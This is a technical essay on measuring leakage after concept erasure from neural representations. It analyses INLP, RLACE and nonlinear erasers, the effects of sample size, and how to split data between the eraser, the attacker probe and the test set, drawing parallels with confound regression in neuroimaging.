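Erasers that remove a probe's weight vector can leave the concept linearly detectable even with unlimited data. Jin and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and the representation is (S + N, N). The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly. Projecting out its weight vector (1, −1) leaves only S + 2N, which still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.70. Mean projection removes the concept in one step, because the class means differ only in the first coordinate and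 removing it leaves just N.

They prove that removing regression directions one at a time takes two steps here, but only one if the representation is (S, N). An invertible linear map connects the two representations, so both contain the same information, and the number of steps depends partly on the coordinates. They object only to the count and accept that other evidence can describe how a model uses its own coordinates. For instance, Joseph and colleagues steered the decoded direction of motion to within half a degree of a target by changing all the probe directions together, but changing one left an error of over 80 degrees.

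Estimation error is also a poor explanation when a new probe recovers all of the original accuracy after one direction is removed. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed one probe direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang attributes this to redundancy and illustrates it with a representation (y, y) that contains the label twice. If the first probe reads only the first copy, removing its direction leaves the second.

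However, the class means in that example differ along (1, 1), and projecting out this one direction removes both copies. The refitted probe's success shows that removing the first probe's direction was not enough, which is what Jiang set out to test, but not that an eraser would need to remove two directions.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares two ways of erasing a concept from real language models, where the concept is whether the model's answer is correct. Before erasure, probes on five models detected it with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.94. RLACE, a method that learns what to project out, reduced these to between 0.48 and 0.51 by removing a single direction. Removing 32 successive probe directions left AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75, so the remaining AUROC does not reliably measure how many directions the concept occupies. For the smallest model, GPT-2, the probe's AUROC before any removal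 was 1.00 on its training data but 0.77 in the evaluation. This suggests that the probes overfitted, so the removed directions probably contained a lot of noise.

Repeating an experiment at several sample sizes helps separate these explanations. Leakage from estimation error should fall as the fitting sample grows, at about the rate given by the attacker formula. Giving the attacker more examples should raise the AUROC, but only up to the limit Φ(√(R/2)), so this increase is not a sign of additional directions. If the AUROC levels off above 0.5 as the fitting sample grows, either the eraser is not removing the full difference of class means, for example because it removes a probe's direction instead, or the test data come from a different distribution.

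## Erasers fitted by iteration, adversarial training or nonlinear features

Mean projection and LEACE are computed from formulas, so the fitting sample affects them only through estimated means and covariances. Other erasers are found by a search that trains classifiers or adjusts a projection until the concept seems to be gone. For these, sampling error also affects when the search stops and which candidate the user keeps.

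### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension. The paper describes repeating this until no new classifier succeeds, but its algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. The team used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of biographies. Other researchers test the classifier on held-out examples after each round and stop when its accuracy falls to chance.

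A classifier's weight vector is harder to estimate than the difference of class means. For a least-squares classifier it is proportional to Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, so errors in the covariance tilt it as well as errors in the means. Suppose that the data are normal, with a true variance of one in every direction within each class, and that n is larger than d. The difference of class means is then the right direction to remove, and one perfect round would be enough. With unpenalized least-squares classifiers, k rounds leave a squared residual on new data of about

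$$R_k \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\tau}\left[\tau + \Delta^2\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{k}\right].$$

This is a new calculation, not a published result. The part with τ is R, the residual after mean projection. The other part comes from the sample mean difference that INLP has not yet removed, and each round shrinks it to d/n of its previous size. The table gives the best linear attacker's AUROC for d = 768, balanced classes and Δ = 2. Before erasure, this AUROC is 0.92.

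| Fitting sample n | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With 1,000 examples, a concept with only one direction seems to need about twenty rounds. Further rounds hardly lower the AUROC, because the remaining difference comes from the estimation error ξ, about which the fitting sample contains no information. Classifiers in late rounds therefore fit mostly noise. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection guards gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and that most of INLP's effects appear after it has achieved linear guardedness.

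Some versions of INLP fit each direction to only part of the data. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would also be hard to predict within professions. The 255,710 training biographies cover 28 professions, an average of about 9,100 per profession, or 12 for each of BERT's 768 dimensions, though classifiers for rare professions had fewer.

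Overfitting does not fully explain why INLP needs so many rounds. Shauli Ravfogel, its first author, has pointed out that INLP must remove many dimensions even on its training data. This alone does not rule out sampling error, because in the calculation above, with 1,000 examples, it takes 18 rounds to bring the squared mean difference in the fitting sample itself below 1% of its original size.

The experiments with larger samples are stronger evidence. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) applied INLP to 7,350 word vectors with 300 dimensions. If sampling error were the only problem, two rounds would leave less than 0.2% of the squared difference, but gender was still detectable after 20 rounds. On BERT representations of biographies, compressed to 300 dimensions, one round of INLP lowered gender-prediction accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%. Removing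 one direction chosen by another method lowered it to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

The main cause is that INLP removes the direction that classifies best instead of the difference of class means, as in the earlier (S + N, N) example from Jin and colleagues. Even with unlimited data, INLP with least-squares classifiers needs one round for each distinct variance among the principal directions that contain part of the class difference, which can mean as many as d rounds. The extra rounds also damage other information. Profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 79.1% to 71.9% after 100 rounds of INLP, but only to 78.9% after the other method removed its single direction.

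### Stopping rules and reused development sets

Jin and colleagues tested a held-out stopping rule on artificial data for which one round of erasure should be enough. Each example has four coordinates: the sine and cosine of a random angle, and two coordinates of independent noise. A linear probe predicts the sine and cosine, and each round removes both of the probe's directions. Under the rule, taken from the video study by Joseph and colleagues, erasure continues as long as the probe explains at least 10% of the variance in the held-out fifth of the data and its average angular error is at most 80 degrees. A second probe met both criteria in 9 of 20 runs with n = 500, and in no runs with n = 1,000 or n = 4,000.

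The extra rounds at n = 500 are more likely due to unfinished training than to overfitting. The targets are exact linear functions of the coordinates, so an exact least-squares fit to five examples would find the right directions. Each probe was instead trained for 100 passes through the data with the Adam optimizer, using batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. At n = 500, the 400 training examples give about 400 steps, and each step changes a weight by roughly 0.001. No weight can then move by much more than 0.4, although the correct weights are 0 and 1. At n = 4,000, there are 2,500 steps. An unfinished first probe points partly in the wrong directions, so removing its directions leaves some of the concept for the second probe to find.

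The held-out results support this explanation. At n = 500, the second probe explained 9% of the held-out variance on average, whereas a probe that had only memorized noise would explain none. The stopping rule had therefore correctly detected that some of the concept remained. Jin and colleagues describe stopping as dependent on both the sample and the optimizer.

More data can also increase the number of rounds. The team added the noise coordinates to the sine and cosine, a change that an invertible linear map can undo. A second probe then passed in 40% of runs with n = 500, 75% with n = 1,000 and 100% with n = 4,000. The extra rounds here come from INLP's choice of direction, and a larger sample only makes them easier to detect.

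A search can also stop too early when it relies on a development set, meaning held-out examples that guide decisions during fitting. Suppose the set has 200 examples, half of them positive, and the probe's true accuracy is 55% after every round. Each measured accuracy then has about a 9% chance of being 50% or lower. If the search stops at the first such measurement, it would have about a 60% chance of stopping by mistake within ten rounds if the measurements were independent. They are correlated because they use the same 200 examples, so the actual chance is between 9% and 60%. The final measurement is also biased downward, because the search stops only when the measured accuracy is low.

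Stricter stopping rules need larger development sets. For their video features, Jin and colleagues also tried stopping only when the confidence interval for the AUROC lay between 0.45 and 0.55 for three rounds in a row. With 200 balanced images, a 95% interval around 0.5 extends about 0.08 in each direction, which is too wide to fit within that range. They concluded that the rule had essentially no power at this sample size. They also noted that they had already used the same images to choose the layer and the probe's penalty.

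### Adversarial erasure

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) is the method that removed gender from the biographies by removing one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues designed it as a game between a projection P, which removes a chosen number of dimensions, and a linear classifier, which predicts the concept from Px. Training alternates between updating the classifier to lower its loss and updating P to raise it. The set of projections is not convex, so RLACE searches a larger convex set of matrices and converts the result to a projection at the end.

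For a binary label and one direction, the solution on the fitting sample has a closed form. The loss is highest when the best classifier is constant, which happens exactly when P removes δ̂ (if the classifier has an intercept or the classes are balanced). Solving the game exactly therefore gives mean projection, with the same residual R on new data. Training against the classifier cannot correct errors in δ̂, because the classifier learns from the same sample.

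In practice the game does not converge smoothly, so RLACE uses a development set to choose among candidate projections. In the word-vector experiment, the program paused every 1,000 batches, trained a classifier to convergence against the current projection, and recorded the classifier's loss. After 50,000 batches, it kept the projection with the highest loss out of 50 candidates. An accuracy measured on the 3,150 development words has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the lowest of 50 independent measurements would be about two points too low. This bias is modest, but it would be about four times larger with 200 words.

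After RLACE, classifiers predicted gender on 4,500 test words with close to 50% accuracy. The experiment's description does not specify which words trained these classifiers. If they were the same words that trained the projection, a result near 50% would follow from the algebra of the same-sample probe. A linear attacker trained on 7,350 other words would reach about 56% by the earlier attacker formula. The choice of training data matters less for the biographies, because RLACE used 100,000 training examples and only 300 dimensions, so even the best linear attacker would be only about two percentage points above chance.

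Adversarial training can fail much more severely when it changes the network itself. Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with a gradient-reversal layer, which trains the network to make an attached gender classifier fail. The attached classifier's accuracy always fell below 55%, but new classifiers recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. With 255,710 training examples, estimation error is too small to explain how much gender information remained in the network.

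### Nonlinear erasers

An eraser must equalize more than the class means to stop nonlinear attackers. An attacker that uses the 768 coordinates of a representation and all their squares and pairwise products has 296,064 features. A sample of 10,000 has 13 examples per coordinate but only one for every 30 features. Many of these features vary little or overlap, and a penalized attacker can't exploit them all, so the d/n formula with d = 296,064 would overstate the practical leakage. Still, a flexible eraser can match two classes closely on its fitting sample without matching them on new data.

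Several methods use a nonlinear classifier or feature map in one of the earlier procedures. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) builds on the RLACE game with a kernel, which compares examples in a space of nonlinear features. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows INLP but trains a neural network in each round and uses its gradient to move every vector toward the network's decision boundary. The user supplies the stopping criterion. Any round can overfit, because a network that has fit noise in its training examples will also move new vectors in meaningless directions.

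Obliviator (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026) trains an encoder in rounds. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) describes each round as reducing the statistical dependence between the representation and the concept while protecting task information, then refining the result in a kernel feature space. Both steps rely on dependence estimated from a sample, so the encoder can remove chance associations and miss real ones.

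Its evaluation uses ten attackers (three neural networks with different random seeds and seven support vector machines with different settings) and reports the highest accuracy. This guards against mistaking one badly trained attacker's failure for successful erasure. The paper identifies poor training as the main reason earlier attackers failed. If all ten attackers share a test set, taking the maximum slightly overstates leakage, which is safer than understating it. However, using more attackers does not compensate for training them all on the examples used to fit the eraser.

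LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), learns a projection that makes the two classes' whole distributions similar, without using an adversary. It measures the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of pairs within each class with that of pairs from different classes. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses in advance how many dimensions to keep and how many passes to make through the data, so the algorithm has no stopping rule based on a development set.

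LEOPARD can still overfit because it chooses the projection that minimizes an estimated discrepancy, so the estimate is too low for the chosen projection. Choosing r dimensions out of d involves r(d − r) free parameters. For 300-dimensional word vectors and r = 150, that is 22,500 parameters, fitted to about 10,800 training words. The direction used in mean projection has 299. Minimizing the discrepancy also does not force the class means to match exactly, so the paper offers a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, which restores the guarantee against linear attackers on the fitting sample.

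### Sample size and the final attacker

No published experiment appears to measure how leakage from Obliviator, LEOPARD or MANCE changes with the size of the fitting sample. MANCE, a newer method, repeatedly trains a neural probe and moves each vector against the probe's gradient, but only in directions along which nearby natural examples vary. Avitan and colleagues compared it with other erasers on 39 combinations of language model and concept, and on 40 attributes of face photographs. They used 7,200 training examples for each language setting and 1,200 for each image setting, but the tasks and models also differ, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of sample size.

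In the same study, the eraser learns from the training split, the validation split only decides when to stop training the probes, and the test split measures accuracy. The final probe, which serves as the attacker, therefore very likely learns from the same training split as the eraser. The strongest version of MANCE starts with LEACE and a step that reduces differences in covariance. When a loss of up to three percentage points on other concepts was allowed, the average leakage was 0.0 points above the majority-class accuracy.

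This does not rule out leakage to an attacker with fresh data. The largest representations in the study have 5,376 dimensions, with only 1.3 training examples per dimension. After LEACE alone, the attacker formula predicts that a linear attacker with another 7,200 examples would be about 65% accurate for a balanced concept with Δ = 2. The later steps of MANCE may change this figure, but they use the same 7,200 training examples, which contain no information about the direction of the error.

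The choice of step also makes the result look better. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage on the test data after each step and reported the step with the least leakage among those that did acceptably little damage. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy is about one percentage point. This selection favors steps where, by chance, the final probe trained badly or the test examples were hard for it. They applied the same rule to the other iterative methods, so the comparison between these methods is less biased than the absolute leakage figures.

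Theory does not yet make up for the missing measurements. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns image generators, sketches an upper bound of order √(VC/n) on the gap between an attacker's sample error and its population error. Here n is the sample size and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The paper concludes that an observed error near 50% implies negligible leakage. This conclusion holds only if the attacker has reached the lowest error possible for its class, which a same-sample logistic probe generally has not done.

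For affine classifiers, the VC dimension is d + 1, so the bound has the same √(d/n) rate as the excess AUROC in the earlier calculation. The bound is far less useful for neural networks, whose VC dimension can exceed their number of weights. The network attackers in the Obliviator evaluation have two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 115,000 weights for a 768-dimensional input. If their VC dimension were about that large, √(VC/n) would be about 4 with 7,200 examples, but an error rate can't exceed 1. If a nonlinear eraser were also fitted on the same sample, the bound would have to cover the eraser and attacker together and would be even looser.

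## How to divide the data between eraser, attacker and test

A leakage measurement uses labelled data to fit the eraser, train the attacker and test the attacker. The same attacker can score above, at or below chance against the same eraser, depending on which examples are used for each step. In the table, A, B and C are separate sets of examples from one distribution, and the attacker is linear.

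| Data for the eraser | Data for training the attacker | Data for the test | Typical AUROC | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Exactly 0.5 | The code works |
| A | A | C | Exactly 0.5 | Nothing about C |
| A | Part of A | C | 0.5 on average | Nothing about C |
| A | B | B | Above 0.5, even without leakage | How easily the attacker overfits |
| A, B and C | B | C | Below 0.5 | Nothing about leakage |
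| A and C | B | C | 0.5 on average | Protection of the examples in C, but not of later ones |
| A | B | C | Above 0.5 if the concept leaks | Leakage to this attacker on new examples |

The first two rows follow from the zero-gradient proof. In the third row, the attacker learns nonzero weights because the class means of a part of A differ slightly even after erasure. But this difference is uncorrelated with the error in the estimate from all of A, and that error is the only source of linear leakage in new data. The weights therefore don't help the attacker on new data.

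In the fourth row, overfitting can look like leakage. An attacker that compares the class means of 2,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions has an AUROC of about 0.81 on those same examples, even if the concept is completely absent. The sixth row covers the case where someone erases the same data they plan to release, which the next section discusses. Only the split in the last row measures what an attacker can learn about new examples.

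### The three-way split

A three-way split keeps the three jobs apart:

1. Assign the examples at random to A, B and C, keeping all examples from one person, patient or video together.
2. Fit the eraser on A. If the eraser has settings to choose, such as a number of rounds, choose them with data from A too.
3. Freeze the eraser and apply it to B and C.
4. Train the attacker on the erased examples in B. Set part of B aside for choosing its penalty or deciding when to stop training.
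5. Test the attacker once on the erased examples in C.
6. Repeat with a new assignment, starting again with a new eraser and a new attacker.

Jin and colleagues used these roles to compare how well a concept survives erasure in different coordinate systems. They divided 1,600 images into about 800 for the eraser, 490 for the attacker and 310 for the test, and made five such divisions. They used part of B to choose the attacker's penalty from four values, separately for every coordinate system and number of erased directions, and then retrained the attacker on all of B. Choosing the penalty separately matters because one that suits one version of the features may make the attacker too weak on another.

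The design of He and colleagues adds probes for the task that the erased data should still support. They divided the people into five folds, and used each fold once as the test set. They then divided the other four folds into a part A with 80% of the people and a part B with 20%, and set aside a tenth of each part for validation. This gives the following shares of all the people in each round:

| Part | Share | Use |
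|---|---|---|
| A, training | 57.6% | Fit the eraser, train the task probes, run the same-sample check |
| A, validation | 6.4% | Choose settings for the task probes |
| B, training | 14.4% | Train the attackers |
| B, validation | 1.6% | Stop training, choose between attackers |
| Test fold | 20% | Test the task probes and the attackers |

After five rounds, the team has tested every person once, using an eraser and an attacker fitted without that person's data. A stricter rotation would also guarantee that everyone's data is used to fit an eraser and to train an attacker. For example, the team could split the data into five equal blocks, use three to fit the eraser, one to train the attacker and one to test it, then shift each role by one block every round.

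Rotation uses all the data, but it gives an average over five erasers rather than a result for one. If the team then fits a final eraser on all the data, none remain to test it. For a strong concept, that eraser would leave a squared residual about 42% smaller than one fitted on 57.6% of the data, so the average makes the final eraser look somewhat worse than it is.

The division between A and B also affects the result. Suppose A and B together contain 10,000 balanced examples with 768 dimensions, and the concept is strong. The earlier attacker formula gives an AUROC of about 0.58 when the eraser gets 8,000 examples and the attacker gets 2,000, and 0.65 when each gets 5,000. The eraser's smaller sample and the attacker's larger one contribute about equally to this increase. Changing only the eraser's sample to 5,000 would give 0.62, and changing only the attacker's would give 0.61. An attacker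 with unlimited data would reach 0.67 against the eraser fitted on 8,000 examples and 0.71 against the one fitted on 5,000, so a small B makes an eraser look more effective than it is.

He and colleagues computed the AUROC within each fold and averaged the results, giving more weight to folds with more positive-negative pairs. Pooling the scores from all folds before computing the AUROC can give a misleading result, because each fold's attacker has its own intercept. In the extreme case, each fold is one example and each attacker outputs a constant. When the held-out example is positive, the training data contain one fewer positive, so the constant is slightly lower. Every positive then scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

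### Fitting the eraser before cross-validation

Erasing the concept from the whole dataset before running ordinary cross-validation pushes the attacker below chance, because the eraser has used the labels in each test fold, even though the attacker never trains on that fold.

The four-point example from the first section shows how. After mean projection, one positive and one negative lie at (1, 0), and one of each lies at (−1, 0). Suppose the first fold contains the positive at (1, 0) and the negative at (−1, 0), and the second fold contains the other two points. A probe trained on the first fold learns that positives are on the right, so it gets both points in the second fold wrong. The same happens if the folds swap roles, so the accuracy is 0% even though nothing about the concept remains in these data.

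In general, take n examples, half of them positive, and k equal folds with balanced classes. Write g_train for the difference of class means in the k − 1 training folds after erasure, and g_test for the difference in the test fold. The eraser has made the difference over all the data zero, and that difference is a weighted average of the two:

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,g_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{k}\,g_{\text{test}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{test}} = -(k-1)\,g_{\text{train}} .$$

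With five folds, the difference between the class means in the test fold is four times as long as in the training folds and points in exactly the opposite direction. Any affine probe that beats a constant on its training folds under logistic loss gives the positives there a higher average score than the negatives, so it must give the positives in the test fold a lower average score than the negatives.

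The size of the effect follows from sampling error, although the formula below is a new calculation rather than a published result. Use whitened coordinates, as before, and a probe whose weights are g_train. Before erasure, each coordinate of the class-mean difference has a sampling variance of 4k/(n(k − 1)) in the training folds and 4/n in the whole sample. The amount by which the first differs from the second has variance

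$$\frac{4k}{n(k-1)} - \frac{4}{n} = \frac{4}{n(k-1)} .$$

Erasure removes the whole-sample difference and leaves this deviation in d − 1 dimensions, so the squared length of g_train is about 4(d − 1)/(n(k − 1)). The test classes are k − 1 times as far apart along the same line, in the wrong order. Their separation is therefore 2√((k − 1)(d − 1)/n) standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the class means,

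$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)(d-1)}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{2(k-1)(d-1)}{n}}\right).$$

For d = 100, n = 1,000 and five folds, the square root in the first formula is √0.396 = 0.63, so the accuracy is about 26% and the AUROC is 0.19. The accuracy would be 38% with two folds and 17% with ten. If every fold consists of one positive and one negative example, the probe ranks every test pair wrongly, regardless of the data distribution.

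The formula does not depend on the strength of the concept, so a concept that a probe could read perfectly before erasure gives the same 26% as labels assigned by coin toss. If the same data were instead split three ways, with 600 examples for the eraser, 200 for the attacker and 200 for the test, the attacker would have an AUROC of about 0.61 for a strong concept. Under the flawed design, this detectable leakage produces a score far below chance, and a reader who counts any score of 0.5 or less as a success would approve the eraser.

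The effect shrinks only slowly with more data because it depends on d/n, as leakage does. With 768 dimensions and five folds, accuracy is about 29% for 10,000 examples and 43% for 100,000. Moderate cases may be the most misleading, since real leakage to a nonlinear attacker could raise accuracy about as much as this effect lowers it.

### Confound regression in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers met the same problem when they removed unwanted variables from their data. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from brain scans without relying on brain size, which differs between men and women on average. A common method is to fit a linear regression from brain size to each feature of the scan and keep only the residuals. They compared the results when these regressions were fitted once on the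 whole dataset and when they were fitted separately on the training data in each fold.

With 217 people, fitting the regressions on the whole dataset gave scores significantly below chance for all analyses of white matter and some of grey matter. Fitting them within each fold gave scores above chance in every analysis. The data were the same, so the below-chance scores are unlikely to reflect anything about brains.

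The effect is clearer in simulations without any true signal, in which Snoek and colleagues varied the number of features and the correlation between the confound and the target. Accuracy after whole-dataset regression fell as either increased, and reached 0% with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target. Accuracy after regression within folds stayed at chance throughout.

When the confound is the target itself, removing it is concept erasure. Regressing a binary label out of every feature subtracts (z − p)δ̂ from each example, apart from a constant shift, just as oracle LEACE does. This edit removes no dimension, so d replaces d − 1 in the formula above. For the 100 examples in their simulations, with 1,000 features and five or ten folds, the formula also predicts an accuracy of almost 0%.

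Snoek and colleagues explain the result through correlations between individual features and the target. In random data, these correlations vary around zero by a predictable amount. Whole-dataset regression makes them vary less, so a feature that correlates positively with the target in the training folds tends to correlate negatively in the test fold. This is the same cancellation, described one feature at a time. In another of their simulations, which had only five features, whole-dataset regression gave reasonable scores, as expected when d/n is small.

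In a later test, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) predicted sex from functional scans of 377 people while controlling for brain size and age (*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*). Regressing out these confounds across the whole dataset brought balanced accuracy close to chance. Regressing them out within folds gave higher scores, which were closer to the model's performance on 54 separate people. The comparison is rough because that group is so small, but its direction agrees with the earlier study.

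However, More and colleagues cite *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* (2020), which compared both schemes, as recommending whole-dataset regression, and mention the argument that more aggressive removal is desirable. But the extra drop in accuracy comes from the link between the training and test folds, not from more thorough removal. On new people, the regression removes no more than its estimated coefficients allow. Fitting within each split has since become established enough that *Family lexicon* (2024) used it to remove the effect of name length from brain responses to familiar people and places.

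However, this remedy is not enough to measure erasure. In the brain studies, the probe predicts gender after the removal of brain size, so it can learn from the same training folds as the regression. An attacker on an erased concept has to predict the same label that the eraser removed. If the attacker and the eraser use the same training folds, the below-chance bias disappears, but the result is as uninformative as the one in the second row of the table of designs, so the attacker needs a third set of data.

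When More and colleagues applied regressions fitted on the training sample to new people, the features still correlated with brain size. This is the leakage that such an attacker would look for. They reasoned that it could not explain their model's success in predicting sex, because the model had learned from data without the confound. That argument is good for a probe of sex, but a new attacker trained to predict brain size could have used the remaining correlation.

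### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

The standard advice in machine learning is to fit every preprocessing step on the training data alone. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much this matters on 2,047 tabular datasets with binary labels. For each dataset, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly, then again on the same folds with one deliberate mistake, and compared the AUROCs.

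Fitting unsupervised preprocessing steps on all the data made almost no difference. The average change was 0.000 for scaling the features and for removing outliers, and about 0.001 for principal component analysis. A chain of scaling, encoding and principal component analysis lowered the average by 0.007.

An eraser fitted on all the data would do far more damage to the same kind of dataset. The median dataset in the study has 1,901 examples and 18 features. For a dataset of this size and five folds, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.39 for an attacker predicting the erased label, which is 0.11 below chance.

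The difference comes from the labels. Scaling changes positives and negatives in the same way, so the class difference in the training folds carries no information about the one in the test fold. The eraser uses the labels to force these two class differences to cancel in every dimension. The error in each coordinate is small, but the errors all have the same sign and the probe adds them up.

Using test labels can also raise the score. Roth also tested target encoding, which replaces a category such as a city with the share of positives in that category. Computing these shares on all the data, including the test set, raised the average AUROC by 0.021 on datasets with categorical features. In target encoding, a test example's label moves its own feature towards that label, whereas an eraser subtracts what the labels have in common with the features.

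This suggests that standardizing the features on all the data is a minor fault in an erasure experiment. It is still easy to avoid, and He et al. did so by standardizing the attacker's inputs with only the training part of B. The eraser's class means or cross-covariance must come from A alone, because they are computed from the labels.

### People, patients and videos

Randomly assigning individual images can put the same person in all three sets. The sets then share errors even if no image appears twice, and this can bias the measured leakage in either direction.

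A test that shares people with the eraser's sample underestimates leakage. Suppose that each person has a fixed label, the eraser's sample contains 20 photographs per person, and two photographs of one person have a correlation of 0.3. Differences between people then account for 90% of the squared error in the estimated class-mean difference, and differences between photographs of the same person account for the other 10%. Other photographs of these people share the error from differences between people, so after erasure the squared difference between their class means would be only about a tenth of that for new people.

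If the same people appear in the attacker's training data and the test data, leakage can look too large, because the attacker may learn to recognize individuals and recall their labels. Roth tested an extreme case by copying test rows into the training data. The inflation was larger for models that can memorize single examples. With 10% duplicates, the average increase in AUROC was 0.44 times its standard deviation across datasets for logistic regression and 1.11 times for decision trees. Photographs of one person are less alike than exact copies, but a neural attacker could exploit them in a similar way.

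He and colleagues therefore kept each person in CelebA, and each patient in the chest radiographs, in a single set. Jin and colleagues did the same with source videos. In TouchMoment, keeping each video in one set also keeps the two frames of each pair together. If the eraser used one frame and the test contained the other, the shared scene would appear with opposite labels in the two sets, which would make leakage look larger than it is.

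This design doesn't work for some concepts. An attacker that identifies speakers must be trained on speech from every speaker it has to identify, so B and C must contain the same people. The eraser's data can still come from different speakers, as in the standard design of Naowarat and colleagues, but then the result includes the effect of changing speakers.

The unit of splitting also limits which new data the results apply to. Splitting by patient within one hospital supports a claim about new patients at that hospital. A claim about other hospitals requires assigning each hospital to only one split, and any extra leakage could then come from a change of distribution as well as from estimation error.

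### Small classes

Splitting the data into three sets takes more examples of the rarer class than splitting it into two. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of each concept class within each task group in the eraser's training data, 30 of each class in the attacker's training data and 20 of each predicted class in the validation data. For the face photographs, they also required at least 100 images of every combination of the two attributes in each test fold. Of their 100 attribute pairs, 85 met this last requirement.

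Such minimums prevent an experiment from breaking down, but they do not make it precise. For an attacker at chance, the standard error of an AUROC measured on n₁ independent positives and n₀ negatives is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} .$$

With 20 examples of each class, the standard error is 0.09, so a 95% interval extends about 0.18 in both directions. Among radiographs without a pneumothorax, each test fold contained 34 with a chest tube and 3,174 without one. The standard error within that group is 0.05, and the thousands of images without a tube hardly reduce it. A standard error of 0.01 with balanced classes requires nearly 1,700 examples of each.

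Small validation sets can also weaken the attacker. He and colleagues trained a logistic attacker and a neural network, and used the validation part of B to choose between them. They wanted the one that better detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, but each validation set had only one to nine images with a tube and no pneumothorax. They therefore used overall AUROC instead, as their plan specified. For two of the three image models, this sometimes selected the weaker attacker. The chosen attackers had average AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnosis groups, whereas the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. Reporting each attacker's results separately shows this kind of problem.

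Discarding examples to balance the data also has risks. Snoek and colleagues removed 40–46% of their subjects so that brain size no longer correlated with gender, and prediction often became more accurate. The removed subjects were harder to classify than the rest. Randomly discarding examples of the more common class avoids this selection but wastes data.

### Score direction and chance results

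An attacker learns from B which class should receive the higher scores, and this order should stay fixed when the attacker is tested on C. Jin and colleagues never reversed it, even when the AUROC fell below 0.5. After they erased ten directions, one of their attackers on TouchMoment had an AUROC of 0.447. They interpreted this to mean that which class scores higher had reversed between the data used to choose the attacker and the data used to test it.

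Reversing such scores, or reporting the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, would turn 0.447 into 0.553 and make ineffective attackers look successful. With 100 test examples in each class, the AUROC of an attacker at chance has a standard error of 0.04, and always choosing the better direction raises its average from 0.5 to about 0.53. In the flawed cross-validation above, reversal would turn an artefactual 0.19 into 0.81, which would look like strong leakage. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check whether the eraser has used the test labels.

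Shuffled labels provide two further checks. The first shuffles only the attacker's training labels, leaving the eraser and the test labels unchanged, to estimate how well an attacker can score by luck. He and colleagues shuffled within task groups and used the upper end of the resulting AUROCs to set a margin above 0.5. The margin was 0.023 for the face photographs and 0.079 for the radiographs. The radiograph margin rests on only 20 shuffles, so the 97.5th percentile that defines it is close to the highest value they saw.

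The second check shuffles all the labels before fitting the eraser and then runs the whole experiment. If every person has a fixed label, the shuffle should move labels between people rather than between images. A three-way split should now give an accuracy of 50% on average, since there is no concept to detect. In the earlier example, fitting the eraser before cross-validation still gives 26%, which reveals the fault. The same-sample probe passes this check because it gives 50% whether or not the concept leaks. The attacker should therefore also be run on unerased data to confirm that it can detect the concept.

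### Repeated splits and reused test sets

Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on which examples fall in each set. But the repetitions share most of their data, so they are not independent experiments. Jin and colleagues compared five coordinate changes on five divisions of their data and described the spread of the 25 differences as a range rather than a confidence interval.

Roth's results support this caution. A common method builds a 95% interval from the standard deviation of the five fold scores divided by √5. For ordinary classifiers, these intervals contained the AUROC on a large separate sample only about 55% of the time, compared with about 87% without the division by √5. Leakage measurements have an additional source of shared error, because erasers from different folds share some of their fitting data.

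Another approach is to resample the test set. He and colleagues drew people or patients with replacement 1,000 times within each test fold and recalculated the AUROC each time. Resampling people instead of images accounts for the similarity between images of the same person. The resulting intervals do not include variation from refitting the eraser and retraining the attacker, a limitation the team acknowledges.

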